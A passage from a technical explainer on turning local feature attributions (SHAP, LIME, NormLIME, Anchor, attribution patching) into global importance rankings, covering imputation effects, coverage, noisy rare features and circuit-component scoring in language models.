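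The result extends to linear models with several features under marginal SHAP, but not to curved models. Suppose a model squares a standard normal feature. If the reference data has no missing values, the SHAP value is $x^2-1$, so a row whose missing value is filled with the mean, zero, gets −1. The absolute value of that attribution is 1, and the model's mean absolute attribution is about 0.97, so filling gaps with the mean would slightly raise the score.

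### Missing values in the training data

Gaps in the test data lower the score in the linear case, but Vo and colleagues argue that gaps in the training data can raise it. The slope is the covariance between the feature and the outcome, divided by the feature's variance. Filling gaps with the mean reduces the variance, because the filled values don't deviate from the mean. If the covariance falls by a smaller proportion than the variance, the slope gets steeper, and the attributions get larger in magnitude in every row where the feature was recorded.

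The covariance can go either way. If the analyst replaces one of $N$ values, $x_i$, with the mean of the others, $\bar{x}'$, the covariance changes by

$$-\frac{1}{N}(y_i-\bar{y})(x_i-\bar{x}')$$

where $y_i$ is the example's outcome and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome.

However, random gaps do not raise the slope on average in this one-feature model. A filled row adds nothing to the sums behind the covariance and the variance, so the slope is the same as if the model were fitted to the recorded rows alone. It may be steeper or flatter than the original slope by chance. Suppose four houses measure 70, 90, 110 and 130 square metres and cost $150,000, $180,000, $220,000 and $290,000.

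| Missing size | Slope after filling with the mean |
|---|---|
| None | $2,300 per m² |
| 70 m² | $2,750 per m² |
| 130 m² | $1,750 per m² |

When features are correlated, filling missing values with the mean shifts the model's slopes systematically. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two features with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and half of the first feature's training values are missing at random. If the gaps are filled with the mean, a linear model fitted to a large sample gives the first feature a slope of about 0.53 and the second a slope of about 1.59, instead of 1 each. The second feature partly substitutes for the first where the first is missing, so missing data can raise the score of a feature that has no gaps.

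An analyst can also fill gaps with random draws from the recorded values. This produces hardly any zeros, but in a one-feature linear model it lowers the mean absolute attribution as much as mean imputation does. If 60% of values are recorded, mean imputation leaves the slope unchanged on average but sets 40% of the attributions to zero. Random draws shrink the slope, and so every attribution, by about 40%.

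### The imputation experiments

Vo and colleagues tested imputation on four public datasets: California house prices, diabetes, the MNIST images of handwritten digits, and types of glass. They deleted between 20% and 80% of the values at random, and repeated each experiment ten times.

They compared six ways to fill the gaps: the mean; MICE and DIMV, which predict missing values from the other features; missForest, which does so with decision trees; SOFT-IMPUTE, which uses simple patterns in the whole table; and GAIN, which uses neural networks. They also trained XGBoost, a popular package for ensembles of decision trees, on the unfilled data, because it can handle gaps.

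On the California data, the most important features were always latitude, longitude and median income. With complete data, latitude came first. With 20% of values missing, median income came first under every method. Its mean absolute attribution then changed as follows:

| Method | 20% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation, then linear regression | about 0.15 | about 0.13 |
| XGBoost on unfilled data | 0.33 | 0.69 |

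The score falls only from 0.15 to 0.13. Under the theorem, it should fall by three quarters with mean imputation and a constant slope, because the share of recorded values falls from 80% to 20%. But the published figures summarise all six imputation methods, and the other five fill gaps with values that vary from row to row, so their attributions need not be zero.

The benchmark in these experiments was a linear regression on the complete data. The contrast with XGBoost therefore mixes the treatment of missing values with the choice of model, since a tree ensemble can produce different SHAP values from a linear model even when nothing is missing. (The paper's description is not entirely consistent. One sentence names XGBoost as the prediction model for all tasks, while others describe linear regression after imputation.)

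The next table shows the average squared difference between each method's SHAP values and those of the model trained on complete data. Glass has no results at 80% because some rows had no values left.

| Dataset | Values missing | Mean imputation | Best imputation method | XGBoost, unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 20% | 0.175 | 0.054 | 0.354 |
| California | 80% | 0.136 | 0.073 | 0.346 |
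| Diabetes | 20% | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| Diabetes | 80% | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.224 |
| MNIST | 20% | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| MNIST | 80% | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.142 |
| Glass | 20% | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
| Glass | 60% | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.149 |

On the California data, XGBoost's difference from the benchmark hardly changes between 20% and 80% missing values. One would expect it to grow if the gaps were the main cause, so much of it probably comes from comparing trees with a linear model. On the diabetes data, the difference more than triples, which suggests that the gaps matter more there. The rise in median income's score from 0.33 to 0.69 is easier to interpret because XGBoost produced both figures. Separating the two causes would require training XGBoost on the complete, filled and unfilled data and comparing the results.

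Better predictions did not always come with more accurate attributions. With 20% of the California values missing, missForest had the lowest prediction error, but DIMV's SHAP values were closest to the benchmark. With 80% missing, XGBoost predicted best, but its SHAP values were the least similar to the benchmark.

Other research finds that imputation affects attributions. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) studies data from several sites, some of which lack whole groups of features. Imputing the missing values before computing Shapley values led to squared errors up to 3.1 times as large as those of methods without imputation. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) lists several studies in which the treatment of missing values changed the explanations, and notes that none of them measured the uncertainty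 that imputation adds.

### When a missing value has a large attribution

In Vo and colleagues' XGBoost models, missing values often had large attributions. With 40% of the California values missing, a missing median income had a SHAP value as high as about 1.6, and a missing latitude or longitude had one as low as about −1.2. XGBoost sends examples with a missing value down one of the two branches at each split, so it can treat them like examples with a high or low value. Vo and colleagues had deleted values at random, so the gaps contained no information about house prices.

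In real data, missing values are often informative. If doctors order a blood test only when they suspect a serious illness, a missing result suggests that the patient seemed well. A model can learn this from a missing-value indicator, an extra yes/no column that records whether the value is missing. The value filled in for the missing result may then have an attribution of zero while the indicator has a large one.

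*Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* uses such indicators. Its models predict whether tiny fat particles that carry RNA drugs will accumulate mainly in the liver or elsewhere. The study covers 476 formulations with 808 features, most of which describe the ingredients' chemistry. Some formulations lack an ingredient, so that ingredient's chemical features have no values. The researchers filled these gaps with the feature's median and added indicators to keep the information about which ingredients were absent. They then merged each indicator's SHAP contributions with those of its original feature to get one score per feature.

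Merging keeps a feature from looking unimportant just because the model mainly uses whether its value is missing. Suppose half of a feature's values are missing. The value column's attribution is zero in those rows and either +0.1 or −0.1, equally often, in the rest. The missingness indicator's attribution is −0.2 where the value is missing and +0.2 where it is recorded.

| How the feature is scored | Mean absolute attribution |
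|---|---|
| Value column only | 0.05 |
| Indicator only | 0.20 |
| Attributions added within each row, then made positive | 0.20 |
| Separate scores added together | 0.25 |

The study does not specify whether it added the attributions before or after taking their absolute values. Separate scores for the value and the indicator are also useful, because a merged score doesn't show whether the model responds to the measured value or to the fact that someone took the measurement.

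Merging can't fully solve the problem when many features are missing together. The nanoparticle data have 162 features for an optional additional lipid. If a formulation has no such lipid, all of these features are missing, and their indicators carry the same information. The models can spread the effect of the lipid's absence over many features, so that each gets a low score.

Random imputation, by contrast, hides the pattern of missing values from the model. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study of dementia risk among UK Biobank participants, used it for its main model. To check whether the imputation affected the SHAP ranking, the researchers refitted the model with the same 38 features, using CatBoost's built-in handling of missing values instead. The same six features ranked highest, including age and a genetic risk score for Alzheimer's disease. Length of mobile phone use shifted the most, falling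 from 25th to 34th place. The researchers therefore based their interpretation mainly on features that ranked high in both models.

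## Which examples to count when a feature is often absent

Feature C has a recorded value in only three rows of the ten-row table, with absolute attributions of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. Its mean absolute attribution is 0.27 over all ten rows, which ranks it third, and 0.9 over the three rows with a value, which ranks it first.

A simple identity connects these scores. Suppose the table has $n$ rows and feature $j$ has a recorded value in $n_j$ of them, so its coverage is $n_j/n$. If its attribution is zero in every other row, those rows add nothing to the total, and

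$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{ij}|}_{\text{all-row mean}}=\underbrace{\frac{n_j}{n}}_{\text{coverage}}\times\underbrace{\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i\ \text{recorded}}|\phi_{ij}|}_{\text{covered-row mean}}$$

For C, this gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Vo and colleagues' theorem about filling in missing values with the mean is a case of the same identity.

| Feature | Coverage | All-row mean | Covered-row mean |
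|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 30% | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| D | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The all-row mean measures how much a feature moves predictions across the whole population, given how often its value is available. A hospital needs this mean to find out how much a blood test contributes to its predictions overall. The covered-row mean measures how much the feature moves a prediction when its value is known, which is what a doctor needs if she already has a patient's result and wants to know how much such results usually affect the prediction.

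### When the other rows are not zero

If the remaining rows have non-zero attributions, the all-row mean is larger than coverage times the covered-row mean. The earlier yes/no feature is "yes" in 1% of examples. With a coefficient of 1, its attribution is 0.99 in those rows and −0.01 in the rest. If only the "yes" rows count as covered, coverage times the covered-row mean is 0.0099. The all-row mean is 0.0198, twice as large, because the many small attributions add up to as much in absolute value as the few large ones.

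Imputed values can matter too, because software often predicts them from other features. *Imputation for prediction* (2024) measured permutation importance separately for test examples where a feature was missing and where it was observed. For the two most important features of each dataset, importance was on average half as large when the value was imputed. But many features were only a tenth as important when imputed, and some were just as important. If C's attributions were also half as large when imputed, its seven other rows would have a mean of 0.45 instead of zero. Its mean over all rows would then be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.45 ≈ 0.59, enough to rank first without leaving out any rows.

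### LIME's global score

The original global score for LIME weights also counts every row. With $w_{ij}$ for the weight of word $j$ in document $i$, Ribeiro and colleagues defined it as

$$I_j^{\text{LIME}}=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_{ij}|}$$

Taking the square root doesn't change the order, so this score ranks words by their total absolute weight. The total is $n$ times the all-row mean, and $n$ is the same for every word, so the all-row mean gives the same ranking.

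The square root does matter for the score's original purpose, which was to pick a few documents for a person to inspect. LIME looks for a set of documents whose explanations together contain words with a high combined score, counting each word once. Suppose one document would add a word with a total weight of 100, and another would add two words with totals of 36 each. Without the square root, the documents would add 100 and 72 to the combined score. With it, they add 10 and 12, so LIME picks the document that adds two words.

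Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to give high scores to words that explain many documents, which makes sense for choosing documents to show. In a ranking of words, though, this scoring favours common ones. A word with a weight of 0.1 in each of 1,000 documents totals 100 and outranks a word with a weight of 0.4 in each of 100 documents, which totals 40. *L2GTX* (2026) still uses the score, applying it to time series with recurring patterns in place of words.

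### Averages over non-zero weights

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, spell out two assumptions behind LIME's score. It assumes that features with larger attributions affect predictions more, and that features that occur more often do too. They question both. The size of a weight can depend on how many features the explanation contains and on the prediction it explains, so weights from different documents may not be comparable. They keep that assumption anyway and try to remove the advantage of frequent words.

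Their simplest alternative divides the total by the number of documents in which the word has a non-zero weight:

$$I_j^{\text{avg}}=\frac{\sum_{i}|w_{ij}|}{\#\{i: w_{ij}\neq 0\}}$$

This assumes that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A word that matters a lot for one class but little in documents about other topics will get a low average.

Their other alternative asks whether a word's weight is concentrated in one class. Let $T_{cj}$ be the word's total absolute weight in documents that the model assigns to class $c$. The method takes square roots, converts them into shares, and computes the entropy, which is zero if one class has everything and highest if all classes have equal shares:

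$$p_{cj}=\frac{\sqrt{T_{cj}}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{T_{c'j}}},\qquad H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$$

It then multiplies LIME's score by a factor that runs from one for the word with the lowest entropy to zero for the word with the highest:

$$I_j^{\text{ent}}=\left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)I_j^{\text{LIME}}$$

In an invented set of reviews, the three scores each put a different word first:

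| Word | Documents | Total weight, positive reviews | Total weight, negative reviews | LIME's score | Average | Entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| great | 100 | 36 | 4 | 6.3 | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| kazoo | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

For "great", the square roots are 6 and 2, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.56. The entropy is 0.69 for "the" and zero for "kazoo", so the factor for "great" is about 0.19.

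With only two classes, the entropy-weighted score can be zero for a word the classifier relies on everywhere. For example, "great" might count strongly towards "positive" in positive reviews and strongly against "negative" in negative ones, so its absolute weight would be split evenly between the two classes.

### Two evaluations with opposite results

van der Linden and colleagues compared the scores on two tasks. One used 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, half of them positive and half negative, and a neural network that classified 85% correctly. The other used about 20,000 posts from 20 internet newsgroups, and a network that identified the right newsgroup about 75% of the time.

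For each score, they removed the highest-ranked words from every test document, up to 20 per sentence and 50 per newsgroup post. They measured the average drop in the predicted class's probability and compared it with the drop from removing random words. LIME's score did only slightly better than random, and removing its first few words had no more effect than removing random ones. Both alternatives, the average and the entropy-weighted score, did clearly better. The average was slightly ahead on the sentences, and the entropy-weighted score was ahead by more on the newsgroup posts, where a word can matter for a few of the 20 classes but not the rest.

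Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) found nearly the reverse in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*. They used Anchor, a method that marks a word as an "anchor" if the prediction usually stays the same when other words change. Their version of the average is the share of a word's occurrences in which it is an anchor. They tested it on tweets about the coronavirus and about a documentary, and on Amazon reviews of toys and household goods.

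| | van der Linden and colleagues | Mor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Local method | LIME | Anchor |
| Words removed | The highest-ranked words in each document | The same 20 words from all documents |
| LIME's score | Barely better than random | Close to the best |
| Average | Much better than LIME's score | Worst |
| Entropy-weighted | Much better than LIME's score | Close to the best |

The two evaluations removed different words, which could explain much of this. Mor and colleagues removed only the top 20 words overall and left documents without those words unchanged. In a test set of 11,000 toy reviews, removing 20 words that occur once each can affect at most 20 reviews, however decisive the words are there. This procedure favors frequent words, as the all-row mean does. Van der Linden and colleagues removed words from every document, so a word's frequency elsewhere gave it no advantage.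 Each procedure therefore favors a particular choice of which rows to count, so neither evaluation can show which choice is right.

The word lists show the problem with both extremes. For toy reviews that were not spam, LIME's score ranked "not", "but", "it" and "the" highest, while the average ranked "narrower", "tipping", "expanding" and "mouths" highest.

Mor and colleagues propose a compromise. With their settings, a word's score is twice its share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchor occurrences. A word that makes up 1% of anchors and 3% of non-anchors gets 2 − 3 = −1, and one that makes up 1% of anchors and 0.1% of non-anchors gets 1.9. A final step makes all scores positive without changing their order. Among non-spam toy reviews, this score moved "broke" and "small" up to fourth and fifth place and brought "waste" into the top ten, although "not" and "but" still ranked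 higher. It did about as well as LIME's score in the removal test, so the main evidence for it is the word lists.

### NormLIME

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, also average over the explanations that use a feature, but give more weight to those in which it dominates. They multiply each absolute weight by its share of the explanation's total:

$$S_j=\frac{1}{\#\{i: w_{ij}\neq 0\}}\sum_{i:\,w_{ij}\neq 0}\frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k |w_{ik}|}\,|w_{ij}|$$

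For the ten-row table, the formula gives C 0.54, B 0.38, A 0.11 and D 0.05. This is the same order as the covered-row mean gives, but A and D fall further behind because they rarely account for most of a row. The method doesn't make rows fully comparable, because doubling every weight in an explanation also doubles that explanation's contribution to the score.

Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME on the MNIST digit images. They showed people pictures of the pixels each method scored as important for a digit and asked which picture best captured it. In 83 completed surveys, NormLIME received 939 votes, LIME's score received 438, and two gradient-based methods received 151 and 132.

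They also removed the pixels that each method ranked lowest, retrained the network and measured the change in its error rate. Removing the half ranked lowest by NormLIME or SHAP did not increase the error rate. When they removed 60% or more, LIME's score and SHAP both did better than NormLIME. NormLIME had a clearer advantage when they ranked the outputs of the network's second convolutional layer instead of the pixels. With 80% of the outputs removed, the error rate was unchanged with NormLIME and 0.3 percentage points higher with LIME's score.

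These results don't show whether averaging over non-zero weights helps, because NormLIME also changes the weighting. The comparison also calculated LIME's score as the square root of the sum of squared weights, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues add up the absolute weights. The two formulas can rank features differently.

### Zero is a poor sign of absence

Dividing by the number of non-zero values gives the covered-row mean only if the feature is absent wherever its attribution is zero. But a feature can be present and have no effect. Suppose C also had recorded values in rows 5 and 6, but its attribution there was still zero. Its covered-row mean would fall to 2.7/5 = 0.54, while the average over non-zero values would stay at 0.9.

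An average over only the non-zero values can fall when a feature becomes more influential. If a word has weights of 0.5 and 0 in two documents, its average is 0.5. If the zero rises to 0.01, the average drops to 0.255.

LIME's limit on the number of words per explanation makes this worse. If a word occurs in 100 documents but is included in only ten explanations, with a weight of 0.3 each time, its average is 0.3 over the non-zero weights but 0.03 over all its occurrences. The omitted weights may not have been exactly zero, but they were usually small. In the MNIST study, every pixel is present in every image, so all the zeros come from this kind of selection or from pixels with no effect.

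A better filter is a record of which values were observed, saved before missing values are filled in. For text, this record is a list of the words in each document. The table shows how each filter treats a row.

| Situation | Attribution | Keep non-zero values | Keep observed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, affects the prediction | Not zero | Keeps | Keeps |
| Observed, no effect | Zero | Drops | Keeps |
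| Missing, filled with the reference value | Zero | Drops | Drops |
| Missing, but the model responds to the filled value or the gap | Not zero | Keeps | Drops |

The last situation is common. The dementia study *ITU-DESC* filled in missing values with random draws unrelated to the participant. Such a draw usually has a non-zero attribution, so a filter for non-zero values would keep it as if it were a real measurement.

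However, dropping the rows where a feature is absent is wrong if its absence is of interest. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* averages over all test formulations and includes the contributions of the missing-value indicators. Its scores therefore reflect how much the absence of an ingredient changes a prediction, which a mean over only the formulations containing that ingredient would leave out.

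### Leaving out rows for one feature at a time

AICO needs a record of this kind because Giesecke and colleagues leave out an example only when they test a feature it lacks. The usual alternative, keeping only complete examples, can discard most of the data. If 20 features each lack 10% of their values, independently and at random, only about 12% of examples are complete. Leaving out examples separately for each feature keeps 90% of them for each test.

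Leaving out the examples where a feature is missing causes no systematic error if values are missing completely at random, although the smaller sample makes the test less likely to detect a feature. If the gaps depend on the data, the score describes only the recorded cases, and Giesecke and colleagues suggest reading it as "observed-data feature importance". This may be the more relevant quantity if the same values will be missing when the model is in use.

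They take this term from Von Kleist, Wendland and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Metrics in the Presence of Missing Data*, who use it differently. Von Kleist and colleagues keep the examples with missing values and ask how much a feature helps given how often people currently measure it. They contrast this with "full-data" importance, how much the feature would help if every value were known. Their measure is closer to an all-row mean, while AICO's rule is closer to a covered-row mean.

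von Kleist (2025), in *Deciding What to Measure*, a dissertation that reprints the paper, shows how far these can diverge. In a simulation, three features were increasingly useful for prediction but had measurement rates of 75%, 50% and 30%. Full-data importance rose from the first feature to the third. Observed-data importance was about the same for all three, because lower coverage offset the greater usefulness.

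If rows are dropped separately for each feature, the ranking also compares scores from different sets of examples. In the ten-row table, B's covered-row mean of 0.5 depends almost entirely on row 1, where C has no value. Over rows 2 to 4, where all four features have values, the means are C 0.9, A 0.3, D 0.2 and B 0.1. When comparing a rarely recorded feature with the others, it is therefore useful to score all of them on the rows where that feature is known.

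### A test ordered mainly for sick patients

Doctors measure troponin, a blood protein, when they suspect a heart attack. The patients they test are not typical, so a high covered-row mean for troponin may not apply to patients who weren't tested.

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with chest pain and 800 without. Doctors test 100 of the first group and 20 of the second. The test result's mean absolute attribution is 0.30 among tested patients with chest pain and 0.02 among tested patients without it. For simplicity, the attribution is zero for untested patients.

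| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All-row mean | (100 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.02) / 1,000 | 0.030 |
| Covered-row mean | (100 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.02) / 120 | 0.253 |
| Estimate if everyone had a test | (200 × 0.30 + 800 × 0.02) / 1,000 | 0.076 |

The covered-row mean is more than three times the estimate for a hospital that tests everyone, because 83% of the tested patients have chest pain but only 20% of all patients do. The all-row mean is too low for such a hospital, because it counts every untested patient as zero.

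The last row of the table uses inverse-probability weighting. Doctors test half of the patients with chest pain, so each tested patient in that group counts twice. They test one in 40 of the others, so each tested patient in that group counts 40 times. This works only if tested patients resemble the untested patients in their group. It also makes the estimate depend heavily on the 20 tested patients who represent 800. If doctors never tested anyone without chest pain, weighting could not represent that group, and even the model's predictions from such patients' test results would be extrapolations.

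The error can also go in the other direction. If doctors order a test only when they are almost sure the result will be high, the tested patients may all have similar values. The test would then hardly distinguish these patients from each other, although it could clearly separate them from healthy people.

None of these scores shows whether doctors should order the test more often. Von Kleist and colleagues propose a separate measure for that, which estimates how much predictions would improve from measuring a feature slightly more often. In one simulation, a feature that never changed over time was important by both the full-data and the observed-data measure, but measuring it again didn't improve the predictions because the model already had its value from the first measurement.

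### High scores from a few rows

C's covered-row mean is based on three rows. In a table with thousands of rare features, some will have a high mean over a few rows by chance, and ranking by covered-row mean will put those features at the top. Mor and colleagues note that their average gives its highest possible score to a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor.

Suppose 1,000 words are equally influential, each with a true mean absolute attribution of 0.1, and individual values follow an exponential distribution, so most are small and a few are large. The next table shows how many words we would expect to look at least two or three times as important as they are.

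| Documents per word | Words scoring above 0.2 | Words scoring above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62 | 6 |
| 5 | 29 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

A word that occurs in thousands of documents and has a true mean of 0.2 would rank behind about 62 of the words that occur in three documents.

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of covered rows. Mor and colleagues leave out words with fewer than five occurrences, and report that this saves a lot of computing time with a negligible loss of quality. In the example above, 29 of the words would still score above 0.2 with a minimum of five, if each word occurred exactly five times. A higher minimum removes more chance results, but also more rare features that are truly decisive. Listing the excluded features separately is safer than treating them as unimportant.

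A gentler remedy is to pull each score towards the overall average, more strongly when it is based on few rows. For example, we can add ten imaginary rows to every word, each with the average value of 0.1. A word with a mean of 0.3 over three documents gets (0.9 + 1)/13 ≈ 0.15, and a word with a mean of 0.2 over 300 documents gets (60 + 1)/310 ≈ 0.20. The number of imaginary rows is a judgement call, like a cut-off, but this method keeps every feature in the list. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) uses a score with a similar correction, a log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior, alongside the score by Mor and colleagues.

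Confidence intervals also show when a score is based on little data. With AICO's method, the range from the smallest to the largest of three effects has only a 75% chance of containing the true median, because all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time. A 95% interval needs at least six covered rows. For C's covered-row mean, a standard t-interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.15, but it assumes a normal distribution, and three values are too few to check that.

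A confidence interval for a feature's importance should be calculated from the number of observed values, excluding any that were filled in. Golchian and Wright (2025) compared imputation methods for permutation importance, partial dependence plots and Shapley values, and found that filling in each missing value only once underestimates the variance. This treats the filled-in values as extra measurements, so the intervals are too narrow.

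### Reporting coverage with both means

A table of global scores should therefore give each feature's coverage, its number of covered rows and both means. If the remaining attributions are zero, a reader can use the identity to calculate one mean from the other, but only when the published figures have enough digits. In the reward-model study by Verhoeven and colleagues, for example, the feature for answers that break the moderation policy was active in 0.57% of pairs, and its mean absolute attribution was 0.00 after rounding. Even if its attribution was zero in all other pairs, its mean when active could be anything from zero to almost 0.9.

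## Pooling attributions for components inside neural networks

The columns of an attribution table can stand for parts of a model instead of its inputs. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Each of its layers contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, whose thousands of neurons process the information at each token. All these components add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

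A circuit is the set of components, or connections between them, that a model uses for a particular task. To find one, researchers usually score every component on many prompts, pool the scores, and keep the components that rank highest. They therefore face the same choices about signs, statistics and rows. They also have to choose how to combine scores across the tokens in a prompt, since each entry in the table may itself be a sum over tokens.

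### Attribution patching

The most direct way to score a component is activation patching, which uses pairs of prompts, such as a question about which country Barcelona is in and the same question about Beijing. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs it again on the Barcelona prompt, replacing one component's activity with its activity from the Beijing prompt. If the loss on the answer "Spain" rises sharply, the component matters.

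This takes one run per component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt gives the language model Chinchilla 70B 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with a gradient:

$$\hat I(n)=\bigl(n(x^{\text{other}})-n(x)\bigr)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Here $n(x)$ is the component's activity on the prompt being explained, $n(x^{\text{other}})$ is its activity on the other prompt, and the last factor is how fast the loss $L$ changes with that activity. If a neuron's activity is 2 on the first prompt and 5 on the second, and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated effect is +0.3. The second prompt is the reference, so a component with the same activity on both prompts has an estimated effect of zero.

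The estimate can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to connections, or edges, an approach called edge attribution patching (EAP). The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. One source of error is that attention weights close to zero or one barely respond to small changes, so the gradient is almost zero even if the swap would change the weight completely. Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Another variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

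### Where the absolute value goes

Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect over prompt pairs. But their estimate averages the absolute values:

$$c(n)=\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[I(n)]\,\bigr|,\qquad \hat c(n)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\hat I(n)|\,\bigr]$$

These quantities differ, since Feature A in the ten-row table would have a true contribution of zero and an estimated one of 0.3. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values first so that positive and negative estimates don't cancel by mistake. This makes sense for their purpose, because they use attribution patching as a first filter and then check the top components with activation patching. Ranking a component too high adds one unnecessary check, but ranking it too low may mean it is never checked.

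They also define a cancellation ratio, which is one minus the ratio of the absolute value of the summed effects to the sum of their absolute values. In the ten-row table it is 1 for A, 0.59 for C, and 0 for B and D. They computed it on 120 prompt pairs for indirect object identification. For example, given a sentence saying that Michael and Jessica went to a bar and Michael gave a drink to someone, the model should answer "Jessica". They report frequent cancellation between prompts but did not measure how much it changes the ranking.

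Other methods keep the signs until after averaging. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) averages each connection's signed scores over prompts, then ranks the connections by the absolute value of the average. This procedure would rank A last.

Unlike the signed means of ordinary SHAP values, these averages show whether a component helps or hinders the task overall, because the explained output depends on the correct answer.

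### Cancellation within one prompt

Positive and negative effects can also cancel before any pooling over prompts. A component can affect the output both directly and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. Taking the absolute value of this total before pooling doesn't correct the error.

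AtP\* addresses this with a step called GradDrop. It computes the estimate once for every layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the absolute values:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl|\hat I_{\ell}(n)\bigr|$$

Here, $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat I_{\ell}$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the component's own layer removes its effect. Suppose the model in the example has ten layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives zero, and the other eight estimates stay at 0.0025. The score is 1.02/9 ≈ 0.11, about twice the true effect, but the component is no longer easy to overlook.

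GradDrop requires an extra backward pass for every layer. Kramár and colleagues found that it helps less when they average over many prompts, because the cancellation it corrects depends on the particular prompt pair.

Effects can also cancel between tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that automatic methods commonly add up a connection's signed scores over all token positions, so a connection with +1 at one token and −1 at another scores zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computed EAP-IG scores separately for each position in five models and found that adding them up with their signs cancelled 7% to 13% of the total absolute score. This loss is modest overall, but individual connections may lose much more. Kramár and colleagues avoid this cancellation by giving each component a separate column for every token position.

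### Sparse learned features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so knowing that it matters may not explain much. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to express the model's activity as features that are easier to interpret. Each feature is a learned pattern of activity, such as one that responds to the word "digital". A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activity at one point in the model from a few features out of a large set. A transcoder imitates what an MLP block does to its input (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024).

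Training penalises the network for using many features at once, so most features are inactive on most tokens. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly a hundred active features per token in sets of 300,000 to 30 million. If a hundred out of ten million features are active per token, the average feature is active on one token in 100,000. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each, and only a few are active on a given input.

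These zeros are measurements, unlike the zeros for a missing blood test. The network computes every feature's activity at every token and sets it to zero if it falls below a threshold, so a record of observed values would mark every token as observed. But they are measurements of learned features, which describe the model imperfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks of a small model with their largest transcoder for it, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts.

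In attribution patching, a feature that is inactive on the first prompt but active on the second can have a large attribution, and an active feature gets zero attribution if the gradient is zero. To average over active tokens, one should therefore select them by activity rather than by nonzero attribution.

### A feature active on 1% of tokens

Suppose an analyst scores two features on 10,000 tokens, and their attributions are zero wherever they are inactive.

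| Feature | Active on | Mean absolute attribution when active | Mean over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1% of tokens | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Common | 60% of tokens | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The common feature scores three times as high as the rare one when attributions are averaged over all tokens, but the rare one scores 20 times as high when each feature is averaged over only the tokens where it is active. The coverage identity still holds if the share of active tokens replaces coverage, which for the rare feature gives 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.02. Whether to average over all tokens or only the active ones depends on the question, as with a blood test that few patients have.

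An active-only ranking, like a ranking of rare words, needs a very large sample. If the average feature is active on one token in 100,000, a million tokens will include only about ten on which it is active.

The active-only mean also depends on whether a row is a token or a prompt. Suppose the 10,000 tokens come from 100 prompts of equal length, all of the rare feature's attributions are positive, and the analyst adds them up within each prompt.

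| Where the 100 active tokens are | Mean over all prompts | Mean over prompts with the feature active |
|---|---|---|
| One in each prompt | 2 | 2 |
| 50 in each of two prompts | 2 | 100 |

Averages can hide ordinary neurons in the same way. Kramár and colleagues observed a few components that respond only to a particular name. A component that matters only when the answer is "Jessica" would matter in 20 of their 120 prompt pairs, so its average effect across all the pairs would be a sixth of its average effect in those 20.

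### Global weights in *Circuit Tracing*

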